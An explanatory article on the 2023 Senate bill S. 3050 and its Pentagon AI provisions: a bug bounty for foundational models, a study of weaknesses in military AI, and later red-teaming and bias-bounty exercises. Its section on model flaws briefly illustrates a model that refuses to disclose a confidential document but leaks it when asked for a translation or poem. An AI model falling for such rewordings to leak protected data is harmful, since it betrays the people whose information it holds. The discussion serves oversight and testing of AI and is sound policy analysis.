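# The Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023 (S. 3050)

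## How four defence bill amendments became a separate Senate bill

Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (S. 3050), a short bill, in the United States Senate on 17 October 2023. Its cosponsors were Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader; Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana; and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico. The bill would have required the Department of Defense to develop a bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for finding and reporting flaws, for the general-purpose generative AI models it was bringing into its operations. The department's AI chief would have had to study the weaknesses of military applications of AI, and the Secretary of Defense would have had to report on ways to improve data sharing across the department. Five financial regulators would each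 have had to send Congress a report on their own "gap in knowledge" about AI.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Armed Services on the day Rounds introduced it. The American Institute of Physics' tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023), shows the introduction as the only action. It also lists three Democratic cosponsors, one more than the printed bill names, so at least one senator beyond the original four signed on. The record shows no hearing or vote, and the bill lapsed in committee when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

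Two of the four duties had by then been law for a year. The Senate had passed all four as amendments to the annual defence bill in July 2023, almost twelve weeks before S. 3050 was introduced, and the final act that December included those two.

### The annual defence bill as a vehicle

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year to set policy for the Department of Defense and related work, such as the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programmes. The act authorises spending but does not provide the money. As LegiList's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* explains, budget authority comes from separate appropriations legislation, which other committees write.

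The amount Congress authorises for a programme can differ widely from the amount it appropriates. S. 3050 would have given two of its four duties to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who heads the Pentagon's data and AI office, announced by Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks in 2021. *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023), produced for the Federation of American Scientists, followed that office's budget. The president requested about $615 million for its largest development line. The Senate's defence bill authorised the full amount, and the House version authorised about $570 million. Senate appropriators then approved $246 million, mostly because they moved functions to other programmes, while the full House approved about $705 million. An agency can therefore receive a new duty in an NDAA with no new money to carry it out. The drafters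 of S. 3050 allowed for this in the bug bounty section, where the duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

Senators attach measures to the NDAA because it passes. Most bills die in committee, as S. 3050 did, but Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, told the Senate in July 2023 that it had used the NDAA for 62 straight years (Congressional Record, 2023). The law firm Akin titled its 2023 summary *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*. ETCentric's *U.S. Senate Aims to Add Cyber Amendments to Defense Bill*, relaying a Washington Post report, described sweeping cyber proposals that senators had "transformed wholesale into amendments" and named Rounds as the sponsor of one for a Pentagon bug bounty programme.

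Amendments to the defence bill do not have to concern defence. The batch that included the AI measures, one of which called for a report from bank regulators, also included sanctions against fentanyl traffickers and a requirement for the National Archives to collect government records on unidentified anomalous phenomena.

The House and Senate each write their own NDAA, and when they go to conference, a committee of members from both chambers negotiates a single text. Each chamber then votes on that text without amending it. The conferees also publish a joint explanatory statement describing what happened to each disputed provision. A measure that only one chamber has passed can be dropped at this stage without any recorded vote against it.

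### From July amendments to December law

The four senators were working together on AI well before any of this text appeared. Schumer met the other three on 17 May 2023 to discuss a comprehensive AI bill, as Axios reported in *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023). Over the summer they held three AI briefings for their fellow senators, which the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), described as culminating in the first classified briefing for all senators devoted solely to AI. (The working group is the same four senators, and the 2024 document is their policy roadmap, of which more below.)

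On 18 July Schumer told the Senate that the managers' package for the defence bill included an AI amendment he had worked on with Rounds, Young and Heinrich. A managers' package is a bundle of amendments already agreed by the senators steering a bill. This one held 51, with 21 from each party and nine bipartisan. In the speech, printed in the Congressional Record, he called the defence bill the Senate's "first opportunity this year to pass real AI legislation". He listed data sharing within the department, risk studies and bug bounties as parts of the amendment, but did not mention the financial regulators. He presented the amendment as a matter of national security oversight.

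Schumer offered a complete substitute for the defence bill on 19 July on behalf of Jack Reed, the Armed Services chair, and the Senate passed the amended bill by 86 votes to 11 on 27 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024). The vote covered the whole defence bill, which authorised some $886 billion, so it is weak evidence of how many senators supported, or had read, the AI provisions.

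DefenseScoop called the four provisions the "Group of Four" in *Lawmakers pass AI 'Group of Four' amendments package in Senate NDAA*, which drew on a copy of the text that the outlet received the day after the vote. The provisions occupied sections 6096 to 6099 and made up a modest part of the defence bill's AI content. Kaushik and colleagues list sixteen AI-related entries in the Senate version, including a broad review of the Pentagon's AI strategy and a prize competition for technology that detects and watermarks AI-generated content.

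| Duty | Senate defence bill, July 2023 | S. 3050, October 2023 | FY2024 NDAA, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' reports on AI in finance | Section 6096 | Section 3 | No section |
| AI bug bounty programme | Section 6097 | Section 4 | Section 1542 |
| Study of weaknesses in military AI | Section 6098 | Section 5 | Section 1545 |
| Report on defence data sharing | Section 6099 | Section 6 | No section |

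The House had passed its own NDAA on 14 July by a far narrower margin, 219 to 210. The tracker's list of AI provisions in the House committee's version has no counterpart to any of the four amendments, so their survival depended on whether the House negotiators would accept them. Congress had produced the previous two years' acts without a formal conference, but this time the chambers convened one, and the conferees filed their report on 6 December. The Senate approved it on 13 December by 87 votes to 13, and the House followed the next day by 310 to 118. President Biden signed the act into law on 22 December as Public Law 118-31.

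The enacted law places the bug bounty and the vulnerability study in a subtitle on artificial intelligence. AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) lists them with the detection and watermarking competition and new guidance on the department's use of AI. Rounds introduced S. 3050 roughly midway between the Senate's July vote and the signing, before any of these provisions was final.

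### The bill and the AI Insight Forums

The text of S. 3050 predates the AI Insight Forums, so it was not a product of them. The bill's four sponsors led these nine closed meetings with invited experts in the autumn of 2023. The Senate had passed the four measures on 27 July, nearly seven weeks before the first forum on 13 September. The senators introduced S. 3050 after that forum and before the second, which met on 24 October.

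Schumer had announced the forums in June, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for the subject (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). More than 150 experts eventually took part. The first meeting included technology executives such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, as well as union and civil rights leaders. The second was about innovation. Later sessions covered the workforce and high-impact uses of AI (1 November), elections, privacy and liability (8 November), and transparency and copyright (29 November). The final two, on 6 December, covered long-term risk and national security.

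The forums closest to the bill's subjects met after Rounds introduced it. The forum on high-impact uses, whose guests included Capital One's chief scientist and the head of the lending company Upstart, met two weeks after S. 3050 was introduced. The national security forum met on the day the conferees filed the final defence bill, too late to shape the two provisions that became law.

There is no sign that the first forum led the senators to revise their July text before they reintroduced it. DefenseScoop quoted the military provisions at some length in July, and the October bill repeats that wording in the core sentence of the bug bounty duty, the clause on Pentagon contracts, the scope of the vulnerability study and the passage on the costs of poor data sharing. The definition of a "foundational" AI model differs by a single comma. Both texts also contain the same error, referring to emergent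 behaviour "as well risks to" privacy, security and accuracy, with a missing "as". The financial section covers the same five regulators and the same "gap in knowledge", and Akin's July summary gives the same 90-day deadline. The order of the four sections is also unchanged. DefenseScoop's quotations cover only part of the package, so there may be small edits elsewhere, but a substantive rewrite looks very unlikely.

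The bill and the forums do share an origin. Senator Martin Heinrich's *READ OUT* on the first forum describes a group that had met every couple of weeks since June to work on AI policy. The July amendments were an early result of that collaboration, and the forums were a separate and much larger one. The summer briefings may well have influenced the amendments, since Schumer spoke on 18 July of preliminary work the Senate had done to inform itself. In a later press release, Senator Mike Rounds presented a different set of AI bills as "following the AI Insight Forums held in late 2023". That description fits those bills but not S. 3050, which began as the July amendments.

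### Why the senators introduced the text again

None of the four sponsors appears to have publicly explained why they put text the Senate had already passed into a new bill while the defence bill was still pending. Akin's notice, *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023), lists the sponsors and contents but gives no motive. A week after the introduction, Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation* (2023) listed his work on AI legislation as far back as 2020 but did not mention S. 3050. The explanations below are therefore inference.

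One possibility is that the separate bill was meant to keep the text available if the conferees dropped the AI provisions from the NDAA. The four measures had no evident counterpart in the House bill, and Schumer had complained in July of the controversy surrounding the NDAA in that chamber. By 17 October the new fiscal year had also begun without a defence act, but this was not unusual, since Congress has enacted the NDAA an average of 43 days into the fiscal year since fiscal year 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service.

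S. 3050 would have been poor insurance against the amendments being dropped from the NDAA, which weakens the theory that this was its purpose. It had not had a hearing and was not going to pass before the NDAA. The financial regulators' reports most needed a second route because they had the least to do with defence, making them an obvious candidate for removal from a defence bill. They were intended for the Senate banking committee and its House equivalent, but S. 3050 bundled them with three Pentagon measures, and the whole bill went to Armed Services.

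A more modest explanation is that the senators wanted the text to have its own name and number, so that colleagues, agencies and lobbyists could refer to it. This fits Rounds's practice. On 26 July, eight days after Schumer had told the Senate that the defence bill contained a bug bounty provision, Rounds introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (S. 2502), a stand-alone bill for a bug bounty programme on "dual-use" foundational models. The provision on regulators' reports also appears separately, in nearly the same words, in Rounds's undated amendment, the *Increasing AI Transparency in Financial Services Act*.

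S. 3050 itself shows signs of this piecemeal drafting. Its bug bounty section assigns the work to a "Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer", the same wrong title that appears in S. 2502, while the next section correctly has "Chief Digital". Someone seems to have combined the parts without reconciling them. On balance, the second explanation is likelier because it assumes less about the bill and matches what Rounds did elsewhere, but the filing pattern doesn't establish intent.

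### The May 2024 roadmap

The separate bill number proved useful once, when the four senators published their roadmap for AI policy on 15 May 2024. The 31-page document set out where they saw enough agreement for Senate committees to start legislating. In the part on high-impact uses of AI, they supported "Section 3 of S. 3050", the section on regulators' reports, which they described as a regulatory gap analysis of the financial sector. The final defence act had already left that section out, but the senators could still cite it from the stalled bill.

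The roadmap also discusses the bill's other subjects, without citing its number. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed bug bounty programmes among the methods of testing AI systems that committees should help to develop and standardise, along with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and commercial auditing standards. This was broader than the Pentagon programme, which was already law. On defence data, the group asked for money instead of another report. It said any emergency AI appropriations should help to remove the barriers between the Pentagon's data sets and make them easier to use for machine learning.

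Rounds had said after the last forums that it was "time for the committees to actually step in". The committee responsible for S. 3050, Armed Services, took no recorded action on the bill in the seven and a half months between the roadmap and the end of the Congress.

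## The bug bounty programme for AI models used by the Pentagon

Section 4 of S. 3050 would have extended bug bounties, an established practice in computer security, to generative AI. An organisation running a bounty publishes rules on which systems outsiders may attack and how. It pays researchers who follow those rules for valid reports of weaknesses, usually more for serious ones. The Pentagon was already using bounties on other systems when Rounds introduced the bill. Perez, who covered the bill for the trade outlet MeriTalk, described bounties as a rapid and cost-efficient way to find unknown vulnerabilities before an adversary can exploit them.

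### Software bugs and model flaws

An office assistant program may have access to a confidential document that it must not disclose. If ordinary software leaks the document, a programmer can usually trace the leak to a missing permission check, add the check and confirm that the leak has stopped. A generative model may refuse a direct request for the document but supply its contents when asked for a French translation. This behaviour comes from numerical parameters set during training, so no single line of code is at fault. The same request may succeed once and fail the next time. Training the model to refuse translations may not stop it from disclosing the document in another form, such as a poem.

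A bounty for models therefore needs rules on matters that are fairly simple for software, such as how often a failure must recur to qualify and whether different wordings of the same trick earn separate payments. The organisers also have to decide what counts as a flaw. Medical advice that varies with a patient's ethnicity for no clinical reason is not a security breach, but a hospital would want to know about it. S. 3050 did not define "bug" or "bug bounty", so the CDAO could have included such cases or limited the programme to security.

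### Which models the bill covered

The bounty programme covered only "foundational" models. The U.S. Senate text defines such a model as an "adaptive generative model" that is trained on "a broad set of ..." and can be used for different tasks with "minimal fine-tuning", or little further training. Unlabelled data, such as raw web pages, has no correct answers attached. The definition has no threshold for size, computing power or risk.

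A general chatbot model is the clearest example of a model that meets the definition. Its developers train it on a vast amount of unlabelled text, then refine it with labelled examples and ratings that people have prepared. This refinement does not disqualify it, because the definition does not require all the training data to be unlabelled. The word "adaptive" is a problem, since most chatbot models do not change their own parameters in use. Reading it as "adaptable" makes more sense, although the definition's wording about different tasks already covers that. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok would all qualify, and the Pentagon had all three on its generative AI portal by the end of August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

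An image classifier trained on labelled aerial photographs to tell trucks from tanks would fall outside the definition because it does not generate anything, it learned from labelled data, and it cannot take on unrelated tasks without substantial retraining. The definition is a poor guide to risk, since attackers can fool classifiers too, and a wrong label in a targeting system could do more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot. It would also exclude a model that is trained on unlabelled satellite images and only produces numerical summaries for other programs, because that model is not generative, even if its summaries have many uses.

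It is less clear whether the definition covers fine-tuned derivatives. If a contractor trains a general chatbot model further on aircraft maintenance manuals, the result most likely qualifies, because it is still generative, still rests on the original broad training, and can probably still do other work. The case weakens as the model becomes more specialised, and the definition sets no point at which a derivative stops being foundational. The underlying general model would qualify in any event, but some flaws appear only in the finished product, for example because of the documents or permissions that the contractor has connected to it.

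### What section 4 required and what it left optional

The bill's main requirement was that the CDAO develop a programme within 180 days of enactment, if Congress supplied the money. It provided only that the officer "may carry out" the programme, so the officer could have complied by writing a design, with a scope, rules and a scale of payments, and never opening it to researchers. Working with other agencies that had expertise in cybersecurity and AI was also optional.

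The clause on contracts looks stricter. Under it, the Secretary of Defense "shall ensure" that "any contract" the department enters into allows for participation in the bounty. The qualifier "as may be appropriate" excludes unrelated contracts, such as those for boots or catering, but it also lets the Secretary decide which AI contracts need the term. That discretion matters because the department's most capable general models come from companies. A company may forbid outsiders to attack its systems, and researchers who do so anyway take a legal risk.

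Two further provisions specified that section 4 would not require the department to use a foundational model or to run the bounty before bringing one into service, so a model could have gone into military operations without any outside researcher having tried to break it.

Within a year of enactment, the CDAO would have had to brief the congressional defense committees on whichever bug bounty programmes "the Chief considers relevant" and on long-term plans for them. A briefing leaves less of a record than the written report the bill required for its vulnerability study. Section 4 set no minimum reward and did not require anyone to repair the flaws researchers found.

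The bill still required the department to design a programme if funding was available, include contract terms where the Secretary thought them appropriate, and give a briefing. It allowed the department to run the programme but did not require it to. There is a reasonable case for this caution, because practice in AI bounties was immature in 2023 and a fixed duty to run one could have delayed useful systems while officials argued over what counted as a flaw. However, a bounty programme can find flaws only if it is run, and an office with other priorities could decline to run it.

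### From Rounds's bill to section 1542

According to Fox News, Rounds had been working on a bounty for more than a year by July 2023. He attributed the defence bill's AI amendments to a report "from last year", in the outlet's paraphrase, by an AI commission he did not name. The most likely candidate, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, issued its final report in March 2021, so either the date was imprecise or he meant another body. He also described the scheme imprecisely, as finding "bugs that use AI", whereas every version of the text concerned flaws in AI models or products that the department was adopting.

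The *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act* (S. 2502), which Rounds introduced on 26 July and Heinrich cosponsored, was the stricter version. It had no condition about appropriations, and its contract clause lacked the words "as may be appropriate". In the U.S. Senate print, its operative text also covered foundational AI "products", whereas S. 3050 covers "models". The word "products" would have been a better fit for flaws in a finished application, though S. 2502 did not define it. The phrase "dual-use" appears only in the bill's long title and did not affect its scope. The bill did not advance beyond the Armed Services Committee.

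The Senate passed the softer wording the next day, as part of its defence bill. S. 2502 therefore appears to be an earlier draft that Rounds filed after the negotiators on the defence bill had already loosened it. There is no record of who asked for the changes. S. 3050 kept both qualifications, and they then became law.

| Point | S. 2502, July 2023 | S. 3050, October 2023 | Section 1542, December 2023 |
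|---|---|---|---|
| Official responsible | Chief Data and AI Officer | Chief Data and AI Officer | Chief Digital and AI Officer |
| What the bounty covers | Foundational AI products | Foundational AI models | Foundational AI models |
| Developing the programme | Required within 180 days | Required within 180 days, if funded | Required within 180 days, if funded |
| Running the programme | Optional | Optional | Optional |
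| Contract terms allowing participation | Required | Required "as may be appropriate" | Required "as may be appropriate" |
| Briefing to Congress | Within one year | Within one year | Within one year |
| Definition of a foundational model | None | In section 2 | In the section itself |

Almost all the differences between S. 3050 and the enacted section, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Research and Engineering Generally*, are in drafting. The law corrects the officer's title. It describes the models as "being integrated into the missions and operations" of the department, where the bill had "Department of Defense missions and operations". In the definition, "can be used" became "may be used" and a comma was removed. The contract clause applies when "the Secretary" enters into a contract, where the bill had "the Department of Defense". The provision about adopting models before a bounty has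 run refers to "integration" where the bill had "incorporate".

Only the clause on collaboration might have changed in substance. The bill allowed the CDAO to work with "other government agencies", which could conceivably include state or foreign ones, while the law specifies federal departments and agencies. The change has little effect, because the clause is optional and does not forbid other partnerships. The heading of the law's first subsection still refers to "products", apparently left over from S. 2502.

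A neighbouring section, numbered 1544 in AGORA's copy of the act's AI subtitle, was more demanding. It required the Secretary to set up a process for checking AI technology against a testing framework, and to stop using technology that failed until it could be fixed. It also required a plan to identify relevant commercial language models and make them available, as appropriate, on classified networks. The section's deadline was 120 days after enactment, or 20 April 2024, so the plan was due two months before the design of the bounty for testing language models.

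### What the Pentagon did after the law passed

Section 1542 was signed into law on 22 December 2023, which gave the CDAO until 19 June 2024 to develop the programme and until 22 December 2024 to brief the committees. There appears to be no public record that the office did either.

This is only weak evidence that the CDAO failed to comply. An internal document could satisfy the duty to develop a programme, many briefings to the defence committees never become public, and a shortage of appropriated money would have excused the office from the first deadline. But a public bounty has to advertise for researchers, so it is unlikely that the CDAO ran a large one under section 1542 without anyone outside noticing.

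Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) describes a related exercise, the first of two planned "bias bounties", which ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 under the CDAO's Responsible AI Division. The software firms ConductorAI and Bugcrowd oversaw it. Participants looked for unknown risks in large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, starting with open-source ones. The CDAO said a second bounty would follow soon but gave no date.

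The first bias bounty opened 38 days after the signing. That left little time to organise an exercise with outside firms, so the CDAO had probably planned it before section 1542 existed. The bounty's subject also only partly matches the law. According to the registration site, the exercise would show how bias might relate to defence uses, but it tested open-source chatbots, which are not necessarily models that the department is bringing into its operations. The CDAO could still have mentioned it in the briefing to Congress, since the law lets the officer decide which bounties are relevant.

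A second exercise tested language models for military medicine. The CDAO ran it under its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, and announced the results on 2 January 2025, eleven days after the briefing deadline. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system volunteered to test three well-known models. They had the models summarise clinical notes and give medical advice as chatbots, using fictional cases instead of real patient records. The organisers concealed the models' identities to limit bias.

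The participants produced more than 800 findings, roughly four each. A department spokesperson said the findings included demographic biases that could affect the military's healthcare system. MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities* counts them all as vulnerabilities, but the department called them "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases". The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many exchanges the testers had with the models or how many findings were serious. It does show that medical staff can find many possible problems that a security researcher might not recognise.

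The exercise differed from a usual bug bounty because the organisers invited staff from within the military health system, and the published description mentions no payment for findings. Both uses were still prospective, so the exercise could find flaws before adoption. The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark data sets for judging future vendors and tools. It was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. DefenseScoop reported no link to section 1542, and the results are not evidence that the CDAO met its duties under that section.

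Congress does not seem to have revised the section since. The edition of the U.S. Code that includes the December 2024 defence act shows no amendment. The December 2025 defence act took a separate approach to the security of military AI. Its Section 1513, set out in the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, requires the Secretary to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, covering threats such as tampering, theft and compromised supply chains. The Secretary must then change the procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it.

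The framework covers AI and machine learning systems in general, so it would include the truck-and-tank classifier that falls outside section 1542. It also puts duties on the companies that build or host the systems, whereas section 1542 only requires contracts to allow participation in the bounty programme. The framework does not include a bounty, so it does not replace paying outsiders to look for flaws that the department and its contractors have missed. Section 1542 as enacted has no end date, and the permission to run a programme did not lapse when the deadlines passed.

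### Proposals for wider reporting of AI flaws

Two proposals from 2026 rely on reporting instead of bounties. One is a bipartisan Senate bill that would direct the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). The bill concerns commercial models already in use at the department.

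The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333) is much wider. Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced it in the House on 18 June 2026 with Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, a voluntary programme for collecting and tracking flaws in all kinds of AI systems, including civilian ones. NIST already operates the National Vulnerability Database, which organisations around the world use to track weaknesses in ordinary software, according to *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Ross's office.

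Ross's substitute text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), supplies the definition that the bounty legislation lacked. An AI flaw is a set of "conditions or behaviors" that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition requires neither malice nor harm. The leaked translation would count, and so would the skewed medical advice if it violated a policy, even an unwritten one. NIST would work with companies, researchers and civil society groups to develop common terms, ways of ranking severity, and norms for when to make a flaw public. The results would feed a national database, either a new one or an existing one that NIST adapts.

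The two schemes could complement each other, because a bounty gives people a reason to look for flaws and a shared database lets others learn from what they find. Section 1542 does not require the Pentagon to tell anyone else about a flaw, even when hospitals and banks use the same commercial model. H.R. 9333 would provide a place to report such flaws, but it offers no reward for finding them and does not require companies to take part.

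Ross, Beyer and the California Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored an earlier version, which cleared the House Science Committee by voice vote in September 2024 but did not become law (CyberScoop, 2024). The committee passed H.R. 9333 in June 2026 in a package of ten AI bills, listed in its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December 2026.

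## The study of weaknesses in military AI and the report on data sharing

Section 5 of S. 3050 would have given the CDAO a year to study how the Pentagon's AI systems might fail in service and whether the department would detect the failures. The study would have been broader than a bug bounty, in which researchers usually look for flaws in one system at a time. It would have covered "artificial intelligence-enabled military applications", a phrase that the bill did not define and that could include anything from a maintenance scheduler to a targeting aid. The bill did not require the department to test or repair any of these applications.

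### Explanations and single models

Part of the study concerned research on "explainable and interpretable" applications. The bill defined neither word, and specialists use them inconsistently. In one common usage, a model is interpretable if a person can directly follow how it reaches a result, as with a short checklist that rates an engine for wear. Nobody can follow a large neural network that way, so engineers use other methods to explain its results afterwards, such as highlighting the part of a photograph that most influenced the label. These explanations can mislead. They may highlight a tank's gun barrel when the model actually relied on the muddy track beside it. The U.S. Senate text also required the study to cover the department's capability to assess the "underlying algorithms and data models", a capability that would help officials check whether an explanation was true.

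The same item covered "transition pathways", the steps that take a research prototype into regular military use. A laboratory can produce a good explanation tool that never reaches a military unit because no programme has the money to buy it or the staff to maintain it.

The CDAO would have had to judge whether existing testing, training and auditing were adequate for individual foundational models, the general-purpose generative models that the bounty covered. The bill listed the risks as privacy, security and accuracy. A model trained on personnel files might repeat a soldier's medical details to another user. An enemy who slipped doctored images into the training data might cause a model to overlook a certain vehicle. Even without enemy interference, a model trained on desert photographs can do badly in snow. The bill also specified that the department should be able to assess models "over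 time". A supplier may update a model every few months, and test results for one version are poor evidence about later versions.

### A fault that neither system has alone

The study was also to cover how several AI applications interact and the department's ability to detect "new, complex, and emergent behavior" among them. Emergent behavior arises when the applications interact and does not appear in any of them alone.

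Suppose a navy uses two programs to watch a coastline. A scoring program uses radar, camera images and the patrol log to rate how suspicious each vessel looks, from 0 to 100. A dispatch program sends a drone to any vessel that scores above 40, and another each time the score rises further. Each time it sends a drone, it logs that the vessel is under watch. The scoring program was trained on years of logs from when human officers chose which vessels to watch, usually for good reason, so it treats each "under watch" entry as evidence that the vessel is suspicious and raises its score.

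For example, a fishing boat with a broken transponder might score 45. The dispatch program sends a drone and logs the flight, the scoring program reads the log entry and raises the score to 60, and the dispatch program sends another drone. The score then rises to 75, although nobody has learned anything new about the boat, and fewer drones are left for the rest of the coast.

Testing each program alone could easily miss this fault. Testers would give the scoring program old logs written by officers, in which "under watch" was informative, and it would do well. They would give the dispatch program a fixed list of scores, and it would correctly send drones to the vessels with the highest scores. The fault appears only when the output of each program becomes the input of the other. To find it, testers would have to run both together on vessels they know to be harmless and check whether the scores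 rise without new sightings.

Joint trials of this kind become impractical as the number of systems grows. Twenty applications make 190 possible pairs, and some faults occur only when three or more systems interact. This is a good reason for a study to cover detecting faults in service as well as testing beforehand.

The bill treated "increased agency" as a separate item but did not define it. The term most naturally means that a system chooses and carries out more steps without a person's approval. An officer who has to approve every flight may well ask why three drones are circling a fishing boat, but a dispatch program that launches them itself removes that chance to catch the error. A system with more freedom can also take more sequences of actions, so a fixed set of tests covers a smaller share of what it might do.

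### Decision support, test capacity and money

Commanders often use AI through a decision support system, software that presents or ranks options for a person to choose from. Section 5 covered the "survivability" and "traceability" of such systems in a contested environment, where an enemy is jamming signals, attacking networks or deceiving sensors. A survivable system keeps working, perhaps with reduced functions, when it loses a data link. Investigators can reconstruct which data and steps led a traceable system to a recommendation. In the coastal case, a good trace would show that the boat's score rose because of the dispatch program's own log entries.

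The CDAO would also have had to list the department's existing metrics, test facilities, audit capabilities and specialist staff, and identify unfunded or underfunded gaps. The list of gaps may have been the most useful part for Congress, because the congressional defense committees include the appropriators, who could have used it to fund specific research or equipment.

### How section 1545 changed the study

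The study became law as section 1545 of the FY2024 NDAA. The enacted version kept the questions about interacting systems and increased agency almost word for word, but it changed the study's scope and who had to conduct it.

Both the July amendment, as Kaushik and colleagues summarised it, and S. 3050 assigned the study to the CDAO, but the final law assigns it to the Secretary of Defense. This formally widens the study's reach, because the Secretary can order the military services and every Pentagon office to contribute. It also makes responsibility less clear, because the Secretary will delegate the work and the law does not specify to whom. The law still requires the CDAO to give the interim briefing, so Congress probably expected that office to do much of the study.

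The law drops the bill's list of bodies to consult. Section 5 of the bill would have required the CDAO to coordinate with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and with the department's policy, research and operational testing chiefs. It would also have let the CDAO consult the Department of Energy, NIST, the National Science Foundation, companies and universities. Section 1545 of the law does not prevent the Secretary from consulting all of them. But it does not guarantee a role for the director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions, even though the study is largely about testing.

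The law also removed from the study any reference to the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. These principles hold that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Under the bill, the study would have identified technical or operational constraints that could keep decision support systems from meeting these principles. Section 1545 retains traceability as a separate subject, but the study no longer has to consider whether a commander could disengage a failing system during a battle. Section 1544 partly makes up for this by requiring its testing framework to put "responsible artificial intelligence principles" into practice. The law also drops a requirement, from the same passage of the bill, that the study weigh the benefits and risks of these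 applications to military missions.

The law also omits "systems warfare" and "systems confrontation". These terms come from Chinese military theory, which treats war as a contest between networks of sensors, command posts, weapons and supplies. An attacker tries to paralyse the enemy's network by breaking its most important links, without necessarily destroying most of its forces. The bill would have had the CDAO consider how vulnerable AI-enabled forces were to this kind of attack and what it meant for deterrence. Without that item, a study could examine accidental faults between systems but largely overlook those an enemy causes deliberately. The reference to contested environments still covers part of the problem, though only for decision support. Section 1544, in AGORA's copy, separately requires criteria that account for weaknesses Chinese or Russian AI could exploit.

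The law also narrowed the funding gaps that the study must identify. Section 5 of the bill covered "gaps or research needs" across all the study's elements, including test facilities and staff. Section 1545 of the law covers only "research gaps" that stand in the way of the technical assessments. A shortage of test engineers or the lack of a suitable range would have fitted the bill's wording, but it is hard to call either a research gap. Either could still appear in the inventory of existing test capacity that the law requires, but the study would not have to identify it as something Congress needed to fund.

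In the section's opening sentence, the law adds the "functionality" of military AI, or how well it works, and removes the department's "capacity to assess" it. The detailed list still includes questions about testing, so this change matters less than it appears to. The study in section 1545 is narrower and more technical than the one in S. 3050, but it keeps the bill's hardest technical questions.

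### The unpublished study and later evidence on testing

The interim briefing was due on 19 June 2024 and the final report on 22 December 2024. Neither the report nor any account of its findings, including those on interaction and agency, appears to have become public. The law required the report to be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, but did not require its publication. As with the bounty, the department may therefore have met the deadlines.

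At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in early 2024, the chair noted that Craig Martell, the first CDAO, would leave on 15 April. His departure came about nine weeks before the interim briefing was due and may have slowed the work, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Later defence acts indirectly show what the department still lacked. Section 1533 of the act signed in December 2025 requires a cross-department team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, two and a half years after the deadline for the section 1545 report and more than three years after the deadline for the testing process in section 1544. The requirement suggests that Congress did not think the existing arrangements were good enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists other measures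 in the same act, including AI content in cybersecurity training and a ban on certain AI systems. Those two measures deal with staff and suppliers, and neither would reveal a fault like the one in the coastal case.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, which independently oversees military testing, to 46 people, about half its previous size. The military services conduct most of the tests, so the cut did not halve testing. But the office reviews their plans and results for Congress, and it now has fewer people to do this for AI as well as for ships and aircraft.

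DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is closer to the technical substance of section 5. It began in 2025 and aims to build a model red team that can attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises. The team is meant to combine attacks on the AI, such as visual patterns that fool a recognition model, with physical, cyber and electronic attacks. Many earlier studies tested attacks on AI in laboratories, but laboratory results are weak evidence of what an enemy could achieve in the field. SABER shows that in 2025 the Pentagon's research agency still regarded realistic security testing of battlefield AI as a capability it had to build. The programme has no evident link to section 1545, however, and is not evidence that anyone completed the study.

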